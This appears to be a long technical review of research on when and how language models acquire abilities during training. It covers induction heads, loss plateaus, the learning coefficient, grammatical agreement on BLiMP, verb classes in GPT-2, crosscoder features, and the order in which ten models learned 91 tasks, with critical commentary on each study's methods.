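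Training with more seeds can reveal two groups of outcomes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, one group of runs mostly succeeded and another mostly failed. The two groups also appeared when the researchers measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer instead of accuracy. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained only one model per size could easily mistake this gradual rise in the chance of success for a size at which the ability suddenly becomes possible.

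### Moving attention patterns back one checkpoint

To find out what changes when copying appears, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that could do the task with the one just before it. An attention head has two jobs. It decides how much to attend to each position, and it computes what information to take from there:

head output = attention pattern × information at each position

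The researchers ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded the attention patterns. They then ran it through the earlier checkpoint once for each head, replacing only that head's pattern with the recorded one. They ranked the heads by how much the replacement raised the probability of the right answer. They left out heads that had merely come to attend more to the first token, which is common in heads with nothing useful to attend to.

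The top 16 heads together closed most of the gap, but according to the companion article, two heads were enough for most of the gain in copying. One attended to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied, as the induction mechanism requires.

The recorded patterns came from the same prompt, so they directed the earlier model's attention to the location of the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the earlier model could already use the information at the right position but attended to the wrong positions, which supports the claim that it lacked the discrimination between positions. The experiment does not show that the 16 heads do the same job on other prompts, because the researchers selected them for their effect on this one. In the seven 410-million-parameter runs mentioned above, the top 16 heads for two different copying prompts had six heads in common on average,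 compared with the one or two expected by chance. In one run they had only two in common.

The same replacement worked on three other tasks. In one, a sentence mentions Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John gives something to, so the next word should be "Mary". Before the model acquired this ability, one of the selected heads attended heavily to "John", and afterwards it attended mostly to "Mary". All these tasks are simple, and none of the models has more than 410 million parameters, so the explanation may not hold for more complex abilities in larger models.

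### One drop in the loss for each row

In ordinary text, researchers don't know in advance which attention pattern is correct, so Baherwani and colleagues designed a task where the correct pattern is known. The model sees 16 random bits and has to output 16 more. Each output depends on three of the input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The output in position 5, for example, might depend on inputs 2, 7 and 11. A table lists the three inputs for each output and stays the same throughout training.

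The task makes gradual progress difficult. A model that attends to only two of the three bits still has to guess, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time. Learning a whole row reduces the loss on that output from ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to zero, which lowers the average loss over all 32 tokens by about 0.02.

The loss of a one-layer transformer with eight heads stayed level for long stretches and then dropped each time the model learned a new row. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the bits in the row being learned. The model learned the rows in different orders in runs with different seeds.

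When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions, the plateaus disappeared. On a harder version with eight relevant bits per row, the model learned the task in under 1,000 steps with the bonus, but made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without it. The bottleneck was finding the right positions, which was harder for the model than working out odd and even.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head in effect searches for the right pattern. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose 8, which is consistent with the second version being harder. But the number of patterns can't be the whole explanation. There are only 496 ways to choose 2 bits out of 32, yet with 32 bits the models almost always failed unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them.

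A search might also explain why larger language models learn to copy earlier, since they have more heads. Adding heads helped on the artificial task, but adding layers made performance worse, and larger Pythia models usually have more layers too. The correct pattern in this task is also fixed by position, while an induction head has to find a new position in every text.

### Stages that the loss does not show

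Researchers can detect a change from attention patterns only if they know which pattern to look for. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoided this requirement by using the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely a model's weights have to be set to keep its loss low.

Imagine a model with a single weight w, whose best value is 0. The table shows how far w can move before the loss exceeds a limit:

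| Loss | Limit of 0.01 | Limit of 0.000001 | Range shrinks by a factor of | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | ±0.1 | ±0.001 | 100 | ½ |
| w⁴ | ±0.32 | ±0.032 | 10 | ¼ |
| Does not depend on w | Any value | Any value | 1 | 0 |

When the limit shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the range shrinks by 10,000 raised to the power of the coefficient. A coefficient of ½ gives 10,000^½ = 100, and a coefficient of ¼ gives 10,000^¼ = 10. If several weights affect the loss separately, their coefficients add up. The total is somewhat like a count of the weights that matter, with each fully used weight counting as ½. A higher total indicates a more complex model.

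For a real network, researchers have to estimate the coefficient. They repeatedly nudge the weights at random while keeping them close to the checkpoint, and measure the average rise in loss. A small rise means many changes make little difference to the loss, so the coefficient is low.

Hoogland and colleagues applied this to a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no feed-forward networks. They divided training wherever the coefficient levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage:

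| Steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three and four tokens and begins to use their positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads develop, and predictions late in a text improve |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no major change |

The loss curve does not clearly mark these boundaries. The order fits the mechanism, because an induction head has nothing to compare the current token with until previous-token heads have recorded which token came before each position. The heads that would later form the circuit began passing information to one another even earlier, between steps 900 and 6,500.

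The word "drives" in the paper's title goes further than the evidence, which shows that the coefficient and the model's abilities changed at about the same times. The researchers leave establishing a causal link to future work. The boundaries between stages also depend on how much they smoothed the curve and how flat it had to be to count as level. The theory defines the coefficient only where the loss is at a minimum, and during training it generally isn't. Still, the first four stages appeared with all five seeds they tried.

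The coefficient fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, which suggests that the model became simpler as the previous-token heads were developing. The researchers cannot yet explain this, and neither can the theory of deep linear networks, in which learning only adds complexity.

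## How language models come to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences

An induction head relies on an earlier copy of the current token, but grammar often depends on a relation between two different words. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the singular noun "cabinet" comes right before the verb. Before language models learn such relations, they go through a period in which their predictions mostly follow word frequency and short word sequences.

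### Minimal pairs and the nearest noun

The standard test is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, or *BLiMP* (2019), which consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs covering 12 areas of English grammar. Linguists wrote templates, a program generated sentences from them, and people recruited online checked the labels. In one pair, the acceptable sentence is "These patients do respect themselves" and the unacceptable one ends in "himself". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

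The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is" share their first five words, so only the verb affects which is more probable. A model passes the test if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even if those probabilities are 0.0005 and 0.0003 and it would almost never produce either verb. A model that gives "are" 0.03 and "is" 0.05 fails. The test therefore measures whether a model tells the two sentences apart, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the model writes grammatical text.

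A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun fails only on pairs where that noun is misleading, as "cabinet" is here. If a test has six equal-sized sets of pairs and only two sets contain misleading nouns, the model scores 67%, and a reader might conclude that it has partly learned agreement.

A test in which every sentence has a misleading noun has the opposite problem, because the noun becomes a clue to the correct verb. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) used sentences with one to four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. A singular noun just before the verb is therefore a sign that the verb should be plural, which is probably why a classifier given only the last word before the verb predicted the verb's number correctly 85% of the time, compared with 67% for always choosing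 the more common answer.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that BLiMP's templates often produce sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. The implausible meanings usefully make it less likely that a model has seen the phrases before. The lack of variety is more serious, since a model could score well on 1,000 pairs by handling one sentence pattern.

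### From word frequency to word sequences

An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting sequences of n words in a text. A unigram model predicts every word in proportion to its overall frequency, a bigram model uses one preceding word, and a 5-gram model uses four:

| Predictor | Words it uses | Choice after "The keys to the cabinet" |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | None | "is", the more common word |
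| Bigram | cabinet | "is" |
| Trigram | the cabinet | "is" |
| 5-gram | keys to the cabinet | "are", if the text contained the phrase often enough |
| Grammatical rule | The subject, wherever it stands | "are" |

The 5-gram model can get this sentence right without any information about subjects. But with one more word, as in "the keys to the old cabinet", "keys" is no longer among the four words the model uses to predict the verb.

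In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) trained five models with 124 million parameters and saved 222 checkpoints of each. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", commas and full stops. After 1,000 steps, or 33 million tokens, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". At step 10,000, one model continued "This is" with "a great way to make a difference in your life."

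The researchers also compared each checkpoint's predictions for a million tokens with those of n-gram models. The correlation with the unigram model peaked at about step 1,000, and the correlations with the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models peaked later, in that order. The five runs' predictions were most similar around the unigram peak, diverged slightly as they approached those of the 5-gram model, and then converged again.

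Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the n-gram stages in the same order across 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on two different data sets. Some were Mamba and RWKV models, which have no attention heads to look back at earlier tokens and instead carry forward a running summary of the text. The researchers trained a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, an RWKV model with 169 million, and a transformer on the same text in the same sequence. From step 80 on, the predictions of all three correlated at 0.93 or more. The n-gram stages therefore do not depend on attention, at least in small models trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

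Michaelov and colleagues then tried to predict the models' log-probabilities from a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and the similarity of its meaning to the preceding words. Together, these explained up to 98% of the variance near the unigram peak, and at least half of the variance in every model after the earliest steps. Larger models moved further from word frequency as training went on, but even they still gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts justified. This bias could lead a model to favour the more common "is" over "are" whether the subject is singular or plural.

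A model can match n-grams closely and still have learned grammar. People write mostly grammatical text, so n-gram counts and grammatical rules agree on most words. Sentences where the two disagree are so rare that a model could get all of them right, or all of them wrong, with little effect on its correlation with n-grams. To find out when a model learns grammatical agreement, researchers have to test those sentences separately.

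### Attention to syntactically related words

Leshem Choshen and colleagues found that on BLiMP, models at first behave like n-gram models and later diverge from them, according to *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023). Chen and colleagues looked for a change inside the model that might explain such progress.

The researchers studied BERT, an older kind of transformer trained to predict a hidden 15% of tokens from the words on both sides. To score a sentence, they hid each token in turn and added up the log-probabilities that BERT gave to the hidden tokens.

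Earlier work had shown that some of BERT's attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", one head might link the object "nests" to its verb "builds", and another might link "ugly" to "nests". For each type of relation, Chen and colleagues chose the head that best identified the related words and counted how often its strongest attention went to the right word. Choosing the best head inflates this score, even in an untrained model, so the score's change during training is more informative than its level.

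In three runs with different seeds, the score jumped within a short window at the start of a steep drop in the loss, which lasted from about step 20,000 to step 30,000. The score then levelled off while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply in the second part of the drop, although it first fell on some of the grammatical tasks. The loss curve alone would not have shown that these were two separate events. Both jumps remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with graded measures, so thresholds did not create them.

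The order suggests that the attention pattern helps the model learn grammar, but many things change during a steep drop in the loss. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened in the training itself by adding a term to the number that training reduces:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between syntactically related words

A positive λ penalizes this kind of attention and a negative λ rewards it. A program identified the grammatical relations in the training text. The results are averages over three runs, measured after 100,000 steps. For GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the researchers trained each model a little further.

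| Attention to related words | Ordinary loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

With the penalty in place throughout, neither the attention score nor BLiMP accuracy showed a clear jump. The penalty seems to have harmed grammar in particular, rather than as part of general damage to the model. It did raise the ordinary loss, but rewarding the attention raised the loss much more (second row), and those models still scored 74% on BLiMP.

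The penalized models still scored 17 points above guessing, compared with 24 for ordinary models, so they lost less than a third of the advantage. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the attention pattern is necessary for grammatical capabilities is therefore too strong. They note themselves that such models eventually develop other ways to represent some of these capabilities.

Across 25 publicly available BERT models that differ only in random seed, the attention score did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy. This would be expected if models need only a certain amount of this attention, because all the finished models had acquired the pattern and small differences above that amount would not matter. The runs with the reward fit this idea, since their BLiMP scores began to climb before the attention score had levelled off.

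The effect of a temporary penalty depended on when it ended. Lifting it after 3,000 steps made the sudden rise in syntactic attention happen earlier and slightly lowered the loss at step 100,000, an advantage that faded with more training. Lifting it around step 6,000 produced the worst models. At about that time, the penalized models had a different drop in loss, apparently because they had begun to rely more on distant words in the context. If the penalty lasted even longer, the sudden rise in syntactic attention no longer occurred. A model can therefore miss a stage of learning because it has already settled on another method.

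### Classes of verbs and individual verbs

Agreement requires a model to treat many nouns as one class, plurals. Jian and Manning asked whether a model learns such classes first or starts with individual words (*Humans and transformer LMs*, 2026). They followed GPT-2 small, an early transformer from OpenAI, through 450 checkpoints of a public training run. They compared verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", with verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk". The next word after "gave ... to the" is usually a recipient, such as "family", while the next word after "goes to the" is usually a place, such as "airport".

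For each pair of verbs, they computed how much the model's predictions for the next word differed:

divergence = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

Here p and q are the probabilities of a word after the two verbs, m is their average, and the sums run over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical and at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If "family" had a probability of 80% and "airport" 20% after one verb, and the reverse after the other, the divergence would be 0.19.

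The difference between the two verb classes became significant 50 steps before verbs within a class started to differ from one another. In a second comparison, between verbs such as "meet" and verbs such as "spray", both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Differences between individual verbs then kept growing until the end of training. In a simple model that only counted which words occurred near each verb, individual verbs diverged before the classes did. GPT-2's order resembles that of deep linear networks, which learn to distinguish animals from plants before they learn to distinguish canaries from salmon.

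The lead of 50 steps is weak evidence by itself. A statistical test over many verb pairs can detect a still tiny difference between classes, whereas the differences within a class had to become large enough to raise an average. The sentences also came from Wikipedia and differed in more than their verbs. A verb of giving usually has an object before "to", as in "gave away free burritos to the", while a verb of motion can come right before "to". A model could use such short sequences to separate the two groups early, without having learned anything about giving or motion.

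Jian and Manning's other tests used minimal pairs, which avoid much of this problem. In "The truck hadn't astounded" and "The truck hadn't fallen", only the first verb needs an object. GPT-2 began to predict different continuations after the two verbs within 100 training steps, and did so for whole classes of verbs at once.

A harder pair was "The person that they sold the land to" and "The person thinks that they sold the land to". Only the second still needs a noun after "to", because in the first "the person" already fills that role. GPT-2 separated the two sets of sentences from the start of training because the word "thinks" occurred in only one of them. Replacing "thinks" with nine different verbs reduced this effect. GPT-2 learned the real distinction at about step 950 for verbs such as "speak" and at about step 1,900 for verbs of giving, so it did not learn relative clauses once and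 apply the rule to every verb. A test using only one of these classes of verbs would have given an emergence point that was off by a factor of two for the other.

### Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

All these tests start from a distinction that the researchers chose, whereas a crosscoder finds distinctions without anyone naming them first. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states at several checkpoints from a shared list of features, only a few of which are active for any token. A feature's contribution can differ between checkpoints. If it is near zero at one checkpoint and large at a later one, the feature formed in between.

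*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2026) reports that most features begin to form around a particular point in training and that more complex ones form later. It distinguishes a first phase, in which the model learns the statistics of the text, from a second, in which it learns features. This agrees with the n-gram results, which came from outputs alone. The paper also traces the features' effects on the model's performance in later tasks, so the features are more than a by-product of the method.

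*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared Pythia checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. In the billion-parameter model, some features initially detected particular tokens, such as the ending "-ans" in "vans". Later features responded to whole groups, such as nouns derived from verbs ("arrival"). Features continued to develop after accuracy on the tests had levelled off, so this change would not have shown up in a benchmark score.

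Going from single tokens to groups does not necessarily contradict Jian and Manning, who found classes first, because the two studies measured different things. GPT-2's predictions for a class of verbs can move together because of one crude internal difference, while the model keeps building more general features for other words long afterward. The classes in GPT-2's predictions also appeared within the first few hundred steps, and the crosscoder could not have recorded anything before 1 billion tokens, which is roughly step 480 in Pythia.

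The choice of checkpoints also affects which features seem to come and go. *Learning to Read Out* used a related method and classified 24% of the features in Pythia's billion-parameter model as peaking early and then fading. When it left out the checkpoints before step 256, the figure was 0.02%.

In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of speech sounds, words and syntax in the activity of models trained on speech and on text, and found that these developed in successive stages. Models may learn sounds and words earlier because they recur far more often than any syntactic pattern, so the order doesn't establish that a model needs the earlier representations to build the later ones.

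### Number inside the model before it reaches the output

A model might represent the number of the subject and still choose the wrong verb. Its last matrix, the readout, contains a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. The model prefers "are" to "is" if this quantity is positive:

preference = hidden state · (row for "are" − row for "is")

The dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results. Imagine hidden states with two components, where the second is 2 after a plural subject and −2 after a singular one:

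| Difference between the rows | Plural subject: (1, 2) | Singular subject: (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Early: (−0.5, 0) | −0.5, so "is" | −0.5, so "is" |
| Later: (−0.5, 1) | 1.5, so "are" | −2.5, so "is" |

The hidden states are the same in both rows of the table. Early on, the model is right half the time, while a probe that reads the second component is right every time.

*Learning to Read Out* found a gap like this in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. On phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", a probe predicted the correct number almost perfectly by step 512, when the model's choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. The researchers tested the probe on nouns it had not trained on, and a second probe given only the words of the prompt stayed near chance. The first probe must therefore have relied on something the model had computed.

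A slow readout is only part of the explanation. The researchers also combined the hidden states from step 512 with the readouts of other intermediate checkpoints, and even the best combination chose the verb no better than chance. The hidden states must therefore have changed before the model could express the distinction. The readout did lag behind for predicting text in general, since replacing the billion-parameter model's readout at step 256 with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50.

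To test whether the readout's speed matters, the researchers trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. The gap between probe and output closed by step 2,048 with the slowest readout and by step 1,024 with the others. This is causal evidence that the readout's speed matters, but it comes from one run per setting, and the models were tested on how common the next token is, not on grammatical agreement. The final losses were almost equal, so a slow readout delays the output but does little lasting harm.

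Wang and colleagues found what looks like a similar lag in the Pythia model with 410 million parameters. A probe's ability to predict the verb's number rose fastest at about step 300, and the model's accuracy on BLiMP's agreement pairs rose fastest between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But these were the sentences where the last word before the verb is enough to predict the verb's number 85% of the time, and the probe's accuracy passed 85% only after roughly 1,000 steps. Its early rise could therefore reflect the misleading nouns instead of the subject, in which case most of the lag would disappear.

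The study's main measure was how strongly the loss depended on the directions in the hidden states that a probe uses. For 11 of 12 linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, this dependence first peaked before the probe's fastest improvement. The same order held for 8 properties when using the highest peak instead of the first, and for only 4 when using the point at which half of the total dependence had accumulated. The claim that the loss acts on a property before a probe can read it therefore depends heavily on which of these moments is used.

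These results show that some information about number is present before the output reflects it, but not that the model already uses that information, because none of the studies removed it from the early hidden states to see what else would change. The lag is short, at most a few thousand of Pythia's 143,000 steps, so it matters mainly for dating capabilities that emerge near the start of training.

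### Comparisons with children

Jian and Manning designed their study to compare two theories of how children learn language. According to one, children first store the phrases they hear and generalize slowly. One piece of evidence is that young children often use a verb only with nouns and sentence patterns they have heard it with. According to the other, children form general categories early. That would explain why they can understand a new verb from the structure of its sentence, and why they make errors like "you can't happy me", which they are unlikely to have heard from adults.

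GPT-2 fits the second theory better. However, influential versions of that theory hold that children are born with some of the categories, whereas GPT-2 started from random weights and had to learn them from text. The model is therefore evidence that a learner can form categories early without having them built in, but not that children do so.

The amount of training data weakens even this modest conclusion. Orhan and colleagues found that their models needed 100 to 10,000 times more data than children do to develop the three kinds of representation. A method that works with that much text might fail with the amount of language a child hears.

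In all three runs that Jian and Manning examined, GPT-2 first learned which verbs need objects, then the classes of verbs, and finally relative clauses. They consider this consistent with theories in which children need simple structures before they can learn complex ones. But simpler structures also tend to be more common, and the study did not separate the effects of simplicity and frequency. An earlier study by Linnea Evanson and colleagues found a similar order in language models, but the skills improved gradually and in parallel instead of appearing one after another.

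Language models and children clearly learn single words in different orders. Chang and colleagues' models began with "the" and punctuation marks, because training improves the prediction of every token and these are among the most frequent. Children usually begin with words for people, things and actions, and often leave out "the" when they first put words together. Part of this difference may come from comparing a model's predictions with a child's speech. Children can recognize words before they say them, so experiments on what they understand would make a fairer comparison.

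## The order in which ten language models learned 91 small tasks

Language models learn words in a different order from children, but they resemble one another in what they learn first. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues propose the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which holds that models acquire skills in a similar order even when their sizes and training data differ, and that they usually learn a skill that combines others after learning those others. This order is unplanned, since a language model is trained on text in a more or less random order.

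### The tasks, the models and the thresholds

The researchers assembled 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones, which chain simple operations together:

| Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| Give the -ing form | run | running |
| Translate from French | bonjour | hello |
| Name the capital | Afghanistan | Kabul |
| Do arithmetic in several steps | Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4 | 28 |
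| Composite: -ing form, then capital letters | run | RUNNING |
| Composite: translate into French, then reverse | hello | ruojnob |

Some of the simple tasks come from a 1976 kit of psychological tests for people, such as rearranging "erte" into "tree".

The models were four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, three OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion, and OLMo-3, Amber and CrystalCoder, with 7 billion each. The researchers count nine models, but their main table lists ten, which matches the 45 pairs they report. They tested roughly 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, or from all 300 billion for Pythia. Neighbouring checkpoints in the longer runs are therefore about 50 billion tokens apart.

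In the main analysis, a task counted as learned once a model's accuracy reached 80%. This is above the guessing rate for every task, but some tasks have so few items that a model can reach it by luck. Three of the logic tasks have only 12 true-or-false questions each. A model that guesses gets at least 10 of them right 1.9% of the time, so over 20 checkpoints it has about a one in three chance of reaching 80% at least once. Liu and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, 80% at three checkpoints in a row, which a guessing model would almost never satisfy.

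### From copying to multistep reasoning

Copying and working out whom a simple pronoun refers to came first. Changing between capital and small letters came next, then word forms such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Harder tasks, including many composites and reasoning in several steps, came last or not at all. The sequence resembles simplicity bias, although here "simple" is only a judgement about the tasks. (Grammar of the kind that BLiMP tests develops mostly before the second of such widely spaced checkpoints.)

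To compare two models, the researchers ranked the tasks by emergence point in each and computed Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of tasks. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. If two models learn five tasks in the same order except that the first two and the last two have changed places, four tasks are each one rank off, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

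Across the 45 pairs of models, the correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Size seems to matter at least as much as model family. The smallest OLMo-2 model correlated at 0.92 with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, which was trained on different data, but only at 0.80 and 0.72 with the larger OLMo-2 models.

### Composite tasks and their components

The second part of the hypothesis is that composites emerge after their components. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than either component. In 19 it came before one of them, and in 3 it came before both. If the order were random, each of these outcomes would occur about 25 times, so composites do tend to follow their components.

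The learning order is weaker evidence that skills build on each other than it looks. Suppose a model has always been able to chain two steps, gets each right 80% of the time, and makes independent errors on them. It gets both right only 64% of the time. It needs about 89% accuracy on each step to reach 80% on the composite task, so the composite crosses the threshold later even though the model had nothing more to learn about combining the steps. Ties also count in favour of the hypothesis, and they are likely when checkpoints are 50 billion tokens apart.

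Some composites have shortcuts, so a model can learn them before their components. Reversing "Afghanistan" and giving the first letter of the result is the same as giving the last letter of "Afghanistan", which requires no reversing. Similarly, the Spanish for "hello" starts with the same letter as "hello", so a model can give that letter without translating. A component can also be harder when tested alone than when used in a composite. All three double exceptions involve the first-letter task, whose sample input is a whole sentence, while the composites built on it use single words. The 22 exceptions therefore don't refute the idea that skills build on each other, but they do show that a composite's name is a poor guide to how a model solves it.

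*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which copying an example gives a different answer from combining definitions. Each prompt defines made-up endings, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The prompt shows three of the four possible combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model must supply the fourth, "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", whereas copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

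The researchers followed OLMo-2 7B through training and blocked its attention to selected words to see which ones its choice depended on. At first the ending in the closest example mattered most. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the word "many" in the question overtook it. Accuracy in choosing among four answers passed the guessing rate of 25% only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model began to write the missing form by itself at about 3.6 trillion. Hundreds of billions of tokens before it preferred the right answer, it could copy the word, give the ending for each property and reproduce the combinations it had been shown. Multiplying the accuracies of these steps can't easily explain the delay, because if each step worked most of the time, the result would be well above 25%. It seems the model still had to learn to combine the steps.

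Further training of other models supports the same conclusion. Penalizing the attention heads that favoured copying did not make a 360-million-parameter model produce correct forms. A larger model did produce them after training on documents in which endings are defined and then have to be supplied. The task can be learned without the long delay, though. When Yang and colleagues trained a Pythia model on it directly, accuracy rose at the same time as the influence of the question, or even earlier.

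### Predicting a learning curve from function vectors

Liu and colleagues also asked whether a model's internal activity reflects the order in which it learned the tasks. They used function vectors, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task such as "give the opposite" inside a model.

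To extract a function vector, Todd and colleagues gave the model GPT-J ten solved examples of a task and a new word, and averaged each attention head's output over many such prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed a rule, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. For a few heads, this raised the probability of the right answer much more than for the others. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads with the strongest effect. Adding it to the hidden state when the prompt contained no examples raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% on average over six tasks, counting only items that GPT-J could solve with examples. This is causal evidence that the vector encodes which task the model should perform.

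For eight of nine models, Liu and colleagues used a simpler version, the average of the whole hidden state. Todd and colleagues had tried such an average on the same test, and it raised accuracy to only 9.5%. Such vectors may still describe tasks well, but the causal evidence for them is weaker.

The prediction works by leaving out one composite task and estimating its learning curve from those of the other tasks:

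predicted accuracy at a checkpoint = sum over the other tasks of (weight × accuracy at that checkpoint)

The weights depend on how similar the tasks' function vectors are. Two numbers measure the result. R² is 1 when the prediction captures all the variation in a curve, and the average error is the typical distance between predicted and actual accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared predictions that used all the other tasks with predictions that used only simple ones:

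| Model | R², all tasks | R², simple tasks only | Average error, all tasks | Average error, simple tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 14 points | 19 points |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 7 points | 21 points |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.84 | 0.86 | 10 points | 24 points |
| Mean of nine models | 0.75 | 0.69 | 11 points | 24 points |

When all tasks were used, R² lay between 0.68 and 0.84. For OLMo-2 13B it was slightly higher with simple tasks only, although the error more than doubled. This could not happen with the usual definition of R², because accuracies between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25. An average error of 0.24 means a mean squared error of at least 0.058, which would limit R² to about 0.77. The reported figure is presumably a squared correlation, which compares only the shapes of two curves. If accuracy rises from 0 to 20, 60 and 80% and the prediction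 is 0, 10, 30 and 40%, the squared correlation is 1 while the average error is 20 points. Such a prediction would give a badly wrong estimate of when a model will reach 80%.

The rise in error shows that composite tasks have something in common that their components lack. Liu and colleagues call it a composition bottleneck, which fits the late combining that Yang and colleagues observed. But the rise also shows that good predictions depend on having tasks similar to the missing one. In OLMo-2 7B, the curve for translating French into uppercase English could be predicted with an error of only 1.7 points, and the other tasks included the same translation in lowercase and translation from Spanish into uppercase English.

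Todd and colleagues found that adding and subtracting function vectors only sometimes produces a vector for the combined task. They took the vector for copying the last word of a list, added the one for naming the capital of the first country and subtracted the one for copying the first word. The result should make GPT-J name the capital of the last country, and it did so 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the model worked from ten examples. A vector built the same way for translating the last word into French succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 45% from examples.

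The method is also limited as a forecast. Liu and colleagues built the vectors only from examples that the model had answered correctly, so a model must already have some success at a task before anyone can compute the task's vector and reconstruct its curve.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

The similarity between models depends heavily on what counts as having learned a task. A fixed threshold is the same accuracy for every model. A relative threshold is a fraction of each model's own best score on the task. For 36 pairs of models, leaving out one Pythia model, the correlations were:

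| A task counts as learned at | Mean correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy, three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the relative thresholds. A weak model whose best score is 4% reaches half of that at 2%, perhaps through one or two lucky answers. They suggest that a fixed threshold marks the point where a computation starts to work, plausibly because the model has formed a circuit for it. This would explain the difference, but they did not look for the circuits.

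Fixed thresholds can inflate the correlation between the orders in which two models learn tasks. Each comparison covered the same number of tasks, about 100, under all four definitions. The smallest Pythia model can hardly have reached 80% on that many, so tasks that a model never learned must have stayed in the ranking, presumably tied for last place. If two models fail the same 50 of 100 tasks and learn the other 50 in unrelated orders, these ties alone produce a rank correlation of 0.86. With 30 shared failures, it is 0.65. Part of the agreement may therefore reflect which tasks are too hard for both models. Computing the correlation only for tasks that both models learned would show how much agreement remains. Some seems to remain, since the mean correlation under the relative thresholds is still about 0.5.

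The order could also arise without a curriculum, because some tasks are harder than others for any model and some require an unfamiliar form of answer. In one vocabulary test, the model must give the number of the right definition of "mumble". A model that knows the word but cannot yet answer by number will fail this test and every other test in that format. Format could also help explain why function vectors predict learning curves. When Todd and colleagues translated the vectors directly into words, the one for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the one for plurals gave "cards" and "stocks". Vectors rebuilt from their top 100 words worked much worse, so the originals contain more than a list of likely answers. But two tasks with the same kind of output may have similar vectors and similar curves for that reason alone.

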